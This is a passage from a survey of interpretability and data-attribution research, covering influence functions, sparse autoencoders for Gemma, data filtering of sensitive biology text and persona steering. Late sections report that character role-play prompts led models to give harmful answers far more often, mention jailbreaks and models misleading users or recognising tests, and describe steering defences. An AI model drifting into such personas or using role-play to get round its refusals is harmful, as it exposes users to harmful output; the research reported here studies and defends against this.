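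In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, a correlation between frequency and accuracy appeared after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. It was largely absent from smaller models. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most frequent 10% of numbers and the least frequent 10% widened over training.

The lack of a correlation in small models is weak evidence that frequency doesn't affect them. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters rarely gave a correct answer, even with 16 worked examples in the prompt, so their accuracy on common numbers could not be much higher than on rare ones. The change at 65,000 steps may partly reflect the larger models becoming accurate enough for a difference to show. Measuring the probability the models assign to the correct answer might reveal an earlier and more gradual effect.

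Factors other than frequency could also explain the correlation. The number 10 is more common than 87, but it is also easier to multiply by. A famous person appears in more documents than an obscure one, and those documents may be better edited and describe the person in more varied ways. The study used the deduplicated models, so if Li is right about the 2.8B model's training data, the counts for that model, the smallest to show the effect, come from the wrong text. Common terms are probably common in both versions of the data, so correcting the counts is unlikely to remove the correlation.

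### When a factual relation becomes linear

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared frequency with a model's internals. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model computes a vector $s$ for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer. The remaining layers then produce a final vector $o$, from which the model predicts "trumpet". These layers are not linear, but for some relations a linear map approximates what they do:

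$$o \approx \beta W s + b, \qquad W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \left.\frac{\partial o}{\partial s}\right|_{s_i}.$$

$W$ describes how much, on average over eight examples, the final vector changes in response to a small change in the subject's vector. The team chose the scaling factor $\beta$ separately for each relation. If the same map works for every musician, the model handles "plays the instrument" in nearly the same way for all of them.

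To test a map, the team used it to work out how to edit the vector for "Miles Davis" so that the model would answer "guitar", then checked whether it did. The share of successful edits is called the causality score. A high score shows that the edited direction affects the model's answer, but does not show whether frequent mentions in the training data caused that direction to form.

Merullo and colleagues measured 24 relations in OLMo 1B and 7B at eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. They also measured them in the finished GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. For OLMo, they counted how often a subject and its object occurred in the same training sequence. Searching about 2 trillion tokens for roughly 10,000 terms took about a day on 900 processors.

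In OLMo, the causality score correlated more strongly with the number of subject-object co-occurrences (0.82) than with mentions of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59). In the two larger models, scores were consistently above 0.9 once a relation's subjects and objects had co-occurred an average of about 1,000 to 2,000 times. In OLMo 1B, this took about 4,000 co-occurrences. Relations that passed the co-occurrence threshold early in training usually had high scores early too, so the amount of training can't be the whole explanation.

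Subject matter is harder to rule out. The relation between a country and its largest city had a high score, while the relation between a star and its constellation had one of the lowest. The two relations differ in frequency, but also in the number of possible answers and the kinds of text that mention them. Merullo and colleagues say they cannot make causal claims because controlled pretraining would cost too much. Recall also does not require a linear map. Given five examples, OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, although its causality score for that relation was only 44% and a star and its constellation had co-occurred about 21 times on average.

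The team also tried to do the reverse and estimate from a model's internals how often an object occurred in its training data. Such a method could reveal something about the training data of an open-weight model whose developer keeps the data private. The team fitted a predictor to measurements from OLMo 7B, applied it to GPT-J and scaled the results for the amount of training. The estimates were within a factor of ten of the actual frequency 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only answer probabilities and accuracy, and 31% for guessing the average frequency. When the predictor was fitted to GPT-J and applied to OLMo, the advantage was much smaller, at 49% compared with 41% for both alternatives.

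| Subject in the prompt | Term counted | Estimate for GPT-J | Actual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menangle Park | Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 |
| Arcturus | Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 |
| Prince William | Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 |
| Prince Harry | Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 |

In the last two rows, estimates for the same term differ by a factor of 44 depending on which of Diana's sons is in the prompt, so a single estimate can be unreliable.

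### Circuits that only look different

A circuit search can also make a model appear to use different mechanisms for common and rare words when it does not. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in five Pythia models from 70M to 1.4B. After a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, plus a control set sampled by frequency, and ran the search three times for each set in each model, giving 75 circuits.

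The circuits differed between frequency bands and were larger for rare tokens, but connections found with tokens from one band also helped on the others. In every model with more than 70M parameters, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a single band also produced different circuits, which means that much of the variation came from the search.

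The tests can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the same procedure distinguished the two rules. The Pythia results give no good reason to think that the models copy rare tokens by a different mechanism, although the study did not look for differences at particular token positions or within components.

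### The influence function

Counts describe the training data but don't estimate what would happen if the data changed. An influence function does this for a single training example $z$. It gives $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ in training and estimates the effect on the loss $L$ for a test example $q$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,q) = \left.\frac{dL(q)}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z).$$

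The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ shows how the loss on the training example $z$ changes with each parameter, which determines the direction in which extra training on $z$ would move the model. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how strongly the rest of the data limits parameter changes in each direction, and multiplying by $H^{-1}$ converts the gradient into a change in the parameters. $\nabla L(q)$ then converts that change into a change in the test loss. A negative influence means that extra weight on $z$ would improve the prediction for $q$.

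For example, a model might have one parameter, $\theta$, which it outputs as its prediction for every input. Its two training examples have correct values 2 and 6, and its loss is the squared error. Training gives $\theta = 4$, the average of the two values. The test example has the correct value 5, so its loss is $(4-5)^2 = 1$ and its gradient is $2(4-5) = -2$. The second derivative of the loss is 2 everywhere, so $H = 2$.

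| | Example A, value 2 | Example B, value 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at $\theta = 4$ | 4 | −4 |
| Influence on the test loss | $-(-2)\cdot\frac{1}{2}\cdot 4 = 4$ | $-(-2)\cdot\frac{1}{2}\cdot(-4) = -4$ |
| Test loss with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, estimated | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| The same, after retraining | 1.040 | 0.961 |
| Test loss without the example, estimated | −1 | 3 |
| The same, after retraining | 1 | 9 |

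The estimates for a small change in weight are very accurate. Removing an example means setting $\varepsilon$ to −0.5, because each example makes up half of the average loss. At that size the estimates are poor, and the one for example A implies a negative squared error, which is impossible. The influence function assumes that the loss keeps changing at its initial rate, but this assumption fails for large changes in weight.

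An influence estimate can disagree with retraining for at least two reasons. The formula assumes a small change to the training data, such as removing one passage among hundreds of millions, and removing a tenth of the data violates that assumption. It also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training a language model before then.

The Hessian is also far too large to compute. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. A common approximation called EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, one based on the layer's inputs and the other on the gradients at its outputs. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with about 34 million.

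### TrackStar and the difference between stating a fact and teaching it

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied a gradient method called TrackStar to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training corpus, a public collection of web text with 160 billion tokens. TrackStar turns each passage's gradient into a shorter vector and compares it with the vector for a test prompt and its answer:

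$$G(z) = R^{-1/2} P\, \frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score}(z,q) = \frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}.$$

$V$ holds the typical squared gradient of each parameter, and dividing by its square root stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating. $P$ is a random projection that compresses each gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536 while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients. $R$ replaces the Hessian and records how the compressed gradients vary together. The team computed it partly from the test prompts to reduce the effect of wording that all the prompts share. The compressed gradients take up 87 terabytes, but the team can reuse them for every new prompt.

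Dividing by the vectors' lengths also matters. Suppose the test prompt and a short relevant passage both have the vector $(1, 1)$, and a long, loosely related page has $(6, -2)$. Without the division, the page scores 4 and the passage scores 2. With it, the page scores about 0.45 and the passage scores 1.

Chang and colleagues tested 5,415 facts, with prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country". They checked whether any of the top ten retrieved passages stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. BM25 is a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query.

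| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |
| Gradient similarity without $R$ or the division by length | 1.5% | 0.04% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages had a larger effect. Many of TrackStar's passages mention only one of the names involved. For example, the model correctly gave "Addis Ababa" as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died. TrackStar's top passage for that answer was about a different man called Alemayehu, so the model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from the name. Other results look like noise. For the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top passage advertised a comedy podcast.

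The one-step test favours gradient methods because the effect of a small training step depends on the similarity between gradients, which is close to what TrackStar calculates. The last row of the table shows that this advantage does not guarantee a good score. A more serious problem is that the test starts from the finished model. If the model learned a fact early in training, the passage that taught the fact may now have a small gradient and a low score. The test therefore measures what another exposure to a passage would do, which can differ from what the original exposure did. Chang and colleagues used it because retraining an 8B model to check each result was not feasible.

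The number of sentences a method has to search also affects how well it seems to work. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, did well when Chang and colleagues gave it only 300 distracting sentences per fact. Its mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct result, was 0.401. When it had to search 19.6 million sentences, its score fell to 0.001.

### Tracing an induction head to its training examples

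The same mathematics can be applied to a single attention head. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, replaced the test loss with a measure $f$ of how well a head does its job, and used only the head's own parameters $\theta_h$:

$$\mathcal{I}_h(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} f^\top H_h^{-1} \nabla_{\theta_h} L(z).$$

They calculated this score for every training sequence in the period when induction heads form, in Pythia models from 14M to 160M parameters. The highest-scoring sequences were very repetitive, which fits the role of induction heads in continuing repeated patterns. These sequences included XML, LaTeX, computer code, database records and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg".

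Chen and colleagues then checked the scores by retraining the models through this period with Pythia's original settings and data order. When they ignored the gradients from the highest-scoring sequences, at most 10% of the total, induction heads formed later or more weakly. When they duplicated those sequences, the heads formed sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random sequences had little effect, so the amount of data alone does not explain the results. The same approach worked for previous-token heads. This is causal evidence about groups of sequences, but it does not confirm the score of any one sequence.

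Retraining also showed that the repetitive sequences mainly affect how quickly induction heads form, and that ordinary text is enough to produce them. The influence scores alone could suggest that a small part of the data creates the heads, since the top 10% of sequences accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. But the models eventually reached similar induction scores whether the team removed or duplicated those sequences, and induction heads continued to develop even when the team ignored 95% of the sequences in part of the period.

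The team also used DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, to describe the patterns in the top 2,000 sequences for the 14M model and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised induction scores by about 10–16% at all four model sizes by the end of the period. In the 160M model, text based on the 14M model's top sequences raised the score by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for text based on the 160M model's own top sequences.

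In-context learning improved and worsened along with the induction heads. Chen and colleagues present this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge that other factors could be involved. Repetitive text could also teach other components to use earlier context, so the experiment cannot isolate the heads' contribution. The ablations by Olsson and colleagues are more specific because they removed the heads without changing the training data.

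The method also counts only a sequence's direct effect on the chosen head, so a sequence that helped form a previous-token head could receive a low score for the induction head that relies on it. The team calculated scores for OLMo 2 1B and 7B but did not retrain the models, and it gives only a few examples for SAE features. There is therefore no comparable causal evidence yet for features or for models with billions of parameters.

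### Retraining a 6.9B model on filtered data

Let $Y_r(D)$ be some property of a model trained on data $D$ with seed $r$. The average effect of a set of documents $S$ over $n$ seeds is

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\big[Y_r(D) - Y_r(D \setminus S)\big].$$

An influence function estimates the model trained without $S$, whereas retraining produces that model and lets researchers measure it. Repeating only the end of training, as in the pronoun experiment with Pythia, saves most of the compute but keeps whatever the model had already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead trained models from scratch to test whether removing text about a sensitive area of biology would prevent a model from learning about that area.

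Their models have the same architecture as Pythia 6.9B and were trained on 550 billion tokens, including a final stage of 50 billion with more specialized text. One filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list. A more selective version sent those documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The stricter first filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage and 9.4% from the final stage. Training for the filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens.

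The team tested knowledge of the topic with multiple-choice questions and with a harder version in which the model scored each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing would get about 25% of the questions right on both.

| Main-stage filter | Final-stage filter | Topic, multiple choice | Topic, answers scored separately | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
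| Terms only | Terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Terms only | Terms and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filtered models had less knowledge of the topic, and their general performance was about the same. They could still answer questions on the topic when the prompt contained the relevant information. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. By contrast, when the team suppressed the knowledge in the unfiltered model after pretraining, further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression, which suggests the knowledge had remained in the model's weights.

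O'Brien and colleagues released filtered, unfiltered and suppressed versions of their models, most with intermediate checkpoints. Researchers could use these to test whether a probe trained to detect knowledge of the topic can distinguish a model that never learned the material from one that learned it but no longer shows it in its answers.

The experiment shows the effect of a large group of documents, but not which of them mattered. Filtering by a list of technical terms also removed harmless scientific papers, so it changed the data on more than one topic. The more selective filter had a similar effect, which suggests that the harmless documents contributed little. The released set does not include a model trained with the same share of documents removed at random, which would have been a useful further control.

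Variation between training runs is harder to judge. The team lists one model for each combination of filters, and the four filtered models appear to share two main-stage runs. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, accuracy was 47.1% without filtering, 54.1% in one filtered model and 47.3% in another. Removing biology text is unlikely to have caused a seven-point improvement, so some of it may come from the seed or from other changes to the data mix. The lower scores on the sensitive topic are more convincing because they appear in every filtered model and on both versions of the test, but differences of one or two points between filters mean little.

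Training with more seeds would settle the question, but it would be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that one run takes $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. A graphics card that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 22,000 hours to do this. At $2 an hour, the rate implied by the Olmo 3 cost estimate, one run would cost about $44,000, and running ten seeds both with and without the filter would cost nearly $900,000. This would answer the question for one set of documents, and a different set would need another ten filtered runs.

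## Gemma: open weights released with trained sparse autoencoders

Google publishes the final weights of its Gemma models but keeps the pretraining data and intermediate checkpoints private. Data attribution needs the training text, so nobody outside Google can apply it to these models. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, does release sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that it has trained on them.

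Releasing trained sparse autoencoders saves other researchers a great deal of work. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the first set, for Gemma 2. Making it took more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes of internal vectors. Google DeepMind's announcement of the release, also titled *Gemma Scope* (2024), compares this to a million copies of the English Wikipedia.

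### What the two releases contain

Gemma Scope has SAEs for three places in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B: the combined outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. It contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in sparsity. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended this to Gemma 3, and Google released the new set in December 2025.

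| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with SAEs on every layer | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Larger models | Three layers of the 27B model | Covered above |
| Chat versions | Three layers of the 9B model | Every layer of every size |
| Directions per SAE | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| Transcoders | One set, for the 2B model | Every layer of every model |
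| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes | About 110 petabytes |

The chat SAEs also differ in their training data. For the first release, the team formatted ordinary documents as chat messages. For the second, it further trained each base model's SAEs on the chat model's replies to real users' prompts.

Gemma 2 normalizes the output of each attention and MLP block, which complicates ablation in the same way as in OLMo 2.

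### The JumpReLU activation function

An SAE first computes a number $z_i$ for each of its directions, $z = W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}$, where $x$ is the model's internal vector. It must then decide which directions are active and how strongly. The Gemma Scope SAEs use a function called JumpReLU:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The SAE learns a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each direction. It reconstructs the vector as $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i d_i$, and training minimizes

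$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is the number of active directions and $\lambda$ is the price of each one.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced this design because the ordinary ReLU function, which only replaces negative numbers with zero, forces a bad compromise. Suppose an SAE has three perpendicular directions, and a vector has the components 4, 0.5 and −0.2 along them. The 0.5 is noise. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the options are:

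| Function | Output | Squared error | Active directions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4, 0.5, 0 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.64 |
| ReLU after subtracting 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 1.29 | 1 | 1.59 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 | 4, 0, 0 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.59 |

Subtracting 1 removes the noise but also shrinks the real signal from 4 to 3. JumpReLU removes the noise and leaves the signal alone.

The threshold is hard to train because a tiny change in it usually leaves the number of active directions the same, which gives no gradient. But the loss averaged over many tokens does change, because some values of $z_i$ always lie close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient from those values. Raising the threshold past one of them increases the reconstruction error but lowers the penalty by $\lambda$, and training settles where the two effects balance. In the example, dropping a component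 $v$ adds $v^2$ to the error and lowers the penalty by 0.3, so the best threshold is $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.55.

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed the model's vectors at least as well as TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of directions for each token. Human raters found the features about equally interpretable, so JumpReLU's advantage is in reconstruction accuracy. Making an SAE larger has limited benefits. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with about 16,000 directions left 24% of the variance unexplained, and one with four times as many left 21%. Both had about 40 directions active per token.

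### Transcoders and the cost of joining layers

An SAE can show what information is present at one point but not how an MLP produced it. For that, researchers use transcoders, which predict an MLP's output $y$ from its input $x$. Most of those in Gemma Scope 2 come in two versions, one of which adds a linear shortcut:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x.$$

The shortcut captures the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the sparse features only have to represent the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that the shortcut improved reconstruction at the same sparsity.

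Transcoders make circuits easier to trace. Suppose feature $i$ in an early layer writes along the direction $d_i$, and feature $j$ in a later layer reads along $e_j$. If a researcher holds the attention patterns and normalization fixed, feature $i$ directly contributes $f_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$ to feature $j$'s input, where $f_i$ is feature $i$'s activation. SAE features before and after an MLP have no such simple relation, because the MLP is not linear.

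A computation can also be spread over several layers, and separate transcoders may then each contain a version of the same feature. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In comparisons that McDougall and colleagues illustrate with Gemma 3 1B, cross-layer transcoders produced simpler circuits, in which fewer features accounted for the same share of the influence on the answer.

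Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. The paper gives no explicit reason, but the likely one is the compute and memory that larger models would require. Each layer needs a separate set of output directions for itself and for every later layer, so a model with $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ sets. The 1B model, with 26 layers, needs 351 sets, while the 27B model, with 62 layers, would need 1,953, each with longer vectors. The team found a way to make computation grow roughly linearly with the number of layers, but the number of parameters still grows quadratically. For the larger models, the release includes crosscoders that cover only four layers.

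### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used Gemma Scope to study why a chat model declines some questions about unfamiliar names but makes up answers to others. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

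For each SAE feature $j$ and each type of name $t$, they calculated

$$s_{j,t} = (\text{share of unknown names that activate } j) - (\text{share of known names that activate } j),$$

and ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types. A feature that scored 0.9 on players, films and cities but 0.1 on songs would therefore rank below one that scored 0.6 on everything. They ran the same search in reverse for known names. The search covered every layer, and the best features were in the middle ones. In the 2B model, the top feature for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", while the top one for known names responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

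Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of the 2B model 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the unknown-name direction to the residual stream, the model refused to answer almost every time. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly. Refusals fell sharply when they changed the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction. The weight change is the most convincing test, because the added vectors were about twice as long as the model's residual-stream vector and could have disrupted the model in other ways, although the team did compare them with random SAE directions of the same strength. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

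The directions also affected recall. In later layers, certain attention heads move facts about a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even when the name was famous. Because the SAEs were trained on the base model, Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training made use of a mechanism the base model already had.

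A different feature, in an earlier Gemma 2B chat model, helped to predict wrong answers. It responded to phrases such as "remains under investigation". In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it was more active before the wrong one 73% of the time, which is better than chance but far from reliable. The team had to use another researcher's SAE for this test because Gemma Scope has none for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

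### Testing feature labels across languages

Researchers often rely on short labels that a language model writes after reading text that activates a feature. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to test whether such labels still fit when the text changes language, script or wording. The label "apologies" would be too broad for a feature that responds only to the English word "sorry". Changing one factor at a time helps show why a label fails. Serbian, for example, uses both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so a researcher can change the script without changing the words.

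The study examines every layer of Gemma 3 27B, then repeats the main analyses on the 12B and 1B models and on Llama 3.1 8B. The overall pattern was similar in all four models, and it also held for SAEs of different sizes and sparsities on the 27B model. The choice of token mattered more. The vector at the last token clearly separated the test conditions from their baselines, but the average over all tokens did not.

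The contents of the release also limit such studies. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page for the 4B chat model's files recommends SAEs with about 64,000 or 256,000 directions, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time. But the release includes SAEs with that sparsity for only four layers per model. A study of every layer has to use other settings, and this one used about 16,000 directions with 10 to 20 active.

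### Feature absorption

A feature with an accurate label can still miss some cases it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied this in the Gemma Scope SAEs with features for a word's first letter. A feature for words that begin with L should activate on "lion". But if the SAE also has a feature for "lion", that feature may include the first-letter information, and the general feature then does not activate, a failure called feature absorption.

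The loss function encourages it. Suppose the vector for "lion" is the sum of a first-letter direction and an animal direction, and $\lambda$ is 0.3 again. Using both features adds 0.6 to the loss. A single "lion" feature that points along their sum reconstructs the vector equally well and adds only 0.3. A researcher who used the first-letter feature as a detector would then miss "lion", and the SAE's reconstruction error would not reveal the problem.

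Feature splitting, in which several narrower features together represent what one broad feature could, is easier to correct than absorption. The study measured splitting by training classifiers on a growing number of SAE features. A second feature improved the classifier considerably for the letter L but made little difference for N. Adding that feature solves the problem for L, but absorption can hide exceptions among many unrelated features. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more directions and in sparser ones, so a larger SAE can be a worse detector.

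Google DeepMind tried to reduce absorption in Gemma Scope 2 with Matryoshka training, which requires small subsets of the directions to reconstruct the vector both on their own and together with the rest. A small subset has too few directions for a separate feature for every animal, so it has to keep the general features.

### Sparse autoencoders compared with simple probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the team that built Gemma Scope, tested whether SAEs were useful for the practical task of detecting prompts with harmful intent from the internal vectors of the Gemma 2 9B chat model. The final test used new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It also included harmless requests that quoted harmful text, such as a request for synonyms of the text's key words.

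A linear probe on the full vector was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A classifier that used one SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A classifier that used about 20 did well on prompts similar to those in training but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, and it too did significantly worse on the new prompts. This probe could use every direction, so a limit on the number of features can't explain the result. The SAE had probably lost information that the task required.

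The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. Harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, also reports that SAE probes did not consistently beat other methods under difficult conditions. The two projects are not independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

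Smith and colleagues gave basic SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. In a reply, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the experiment was not a fair test of SAEs, because even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers. A classifier based on a few understandable concepts, he argued, would not necessarily work better on new data. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features, for example by removing gender features from a classifier that predicts occupations. But he acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words had worked well on that task.

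The team answered that it had also considered failures on other tasks and the known flaws of SAEs. It would have accepted SAE results slightly worse than the probe's, but it took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Another commenter pointed out that a probe learns from labelled examples of the exact concept being tested, while an SAE has to find concepts without labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse.

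These results are a good reason to try a linear probe first when researchers have labelled examples, but they are less informative about how to find behaviour that nobody has thought to label. Ferrando and colleagues had labels for known and unknown names but compared their steering with random directions, so their results don't show that an SAE feature works better than a direction from a simpler method.

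### One family and one method

In its 2024 announcement, Google DeepMind said it hoped to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open interpretability research. With free SAEs, researchers can start a study without training their own, and different groups can examine exactly the same feature. The SAEs also make it easier to compare new methods with old ones. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), for example, compares new SAEs with Gemma Scope's at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

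That paper appeared in October 2026, more than two years after Google released the model. Researchers who choose a model for its SAEs may study an old one, or use an SAE where a probe would be enough. Studies that use the same SAEs also share their errors. If an SAE lacks a concept, they will all miss it, so their agreement is weak evidence that the concept is absent from the model. Gemma Scope 2 helps to check for this by including versions of some SAEs trained from different seeds, but only for one combination of size and sparsity at the selected layers. Repeating a result in another model family, as Ferrando and colleagues did with Llama, is a stronger check.

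Google kept releasing these tools after its priorities changed. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that the team no longer prioritizes basic SAE research but says that it hopes the release will still be useful. Google does not seem to have released an equivalent for Gemma 4. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project from May, reports that none was available, so its team trained its own SAE for one of the small Gemma 4 models. In July, the web page for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* still presented the Gemma 3 tools. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring SAE features, lists Gemma 4 SAEs that an outside group, Decode Research, released in May. The site's page for the E4B model shows one SAE, at layer 21, with about 65,000 directions, so anyone tracing a circuit through all of Gemma 4's layers would first have to train most of the tools.

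## Llama, Qwen and other larger open-weight models

Some questions need a more capable model than GPT-2 or Pythia. Researchers can study how a model drifts out of its assistant character only if it has been trained to have one, and a model that rarely solves a problem produces little reasoning worth analysing. A model must also understand its situation fairly well before it can mislead a user or recognize a test. To study these behaviours, and the traits that models pick up in fine-tuning, researchers mostly use post-trained models with billions of parameters. Besides Gemma, the main families are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek's models.

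### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues studied traits such as cruelty and flattery in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that each trait corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, which they called a persona vector. To find one, a researcher gives the model the same questions under two instructions, one that calls for the trait and one that calls for its opposite. A second language model grades the answers, and the researcher keeps only those that are coherent and follow the instruction. The persona vector is the difference between the average internal vectors for the two sets of answers:

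$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}.$$

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, which gave 100 answers per trait. To steer a model, they added the vector at one layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the average length of the residual-stream vector at that layer. If $c$ is 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical internal vector.

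In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to 275 characters in three larger models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They combined five descriptions of each character with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers per character. They then averaged the model's internal vectors over the answers in which it played the part. In every model, the direction along which these averages varied most ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to characters such as reviewers and consultants. The models' ordinary answers lay near the consultants' end, so they defined an Assistant Axis as the average vector for ordinary answers minus the average over all the characters.

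A model's position on the axis affects its behaviour. When a prompt told the models to play a character likely to help with a harmful request, they gave harmful answers 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the request alone. Steering them towards the assistant end significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers to the role-play prompts. The models also moved along the axis during ordinary conversations, in which other AI models played the users. They stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness.

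Distance from the assistant end only roughly predicts how often the models give harmful answers, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The models gave more harmful answers when playing demons than when playing angels, although both roles are about equally far from the assistant.

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position $\tau$ on the axis. With the axis $v$ scaled to length 1, the rule is

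$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0).$$

If $v$ points along the first of two coordinates and $\tau$ is 5, the vector $(2, 3)$ becomes $(5, 3)$, while $(7, 3)$ stays unchanged. Ordinary steering would have shifted both vectors. The rule cut harmful answers to the character prompts by nearly 60% when applied to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80, without lowering scores on four ability tests. The team chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these same kinds of test, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller.

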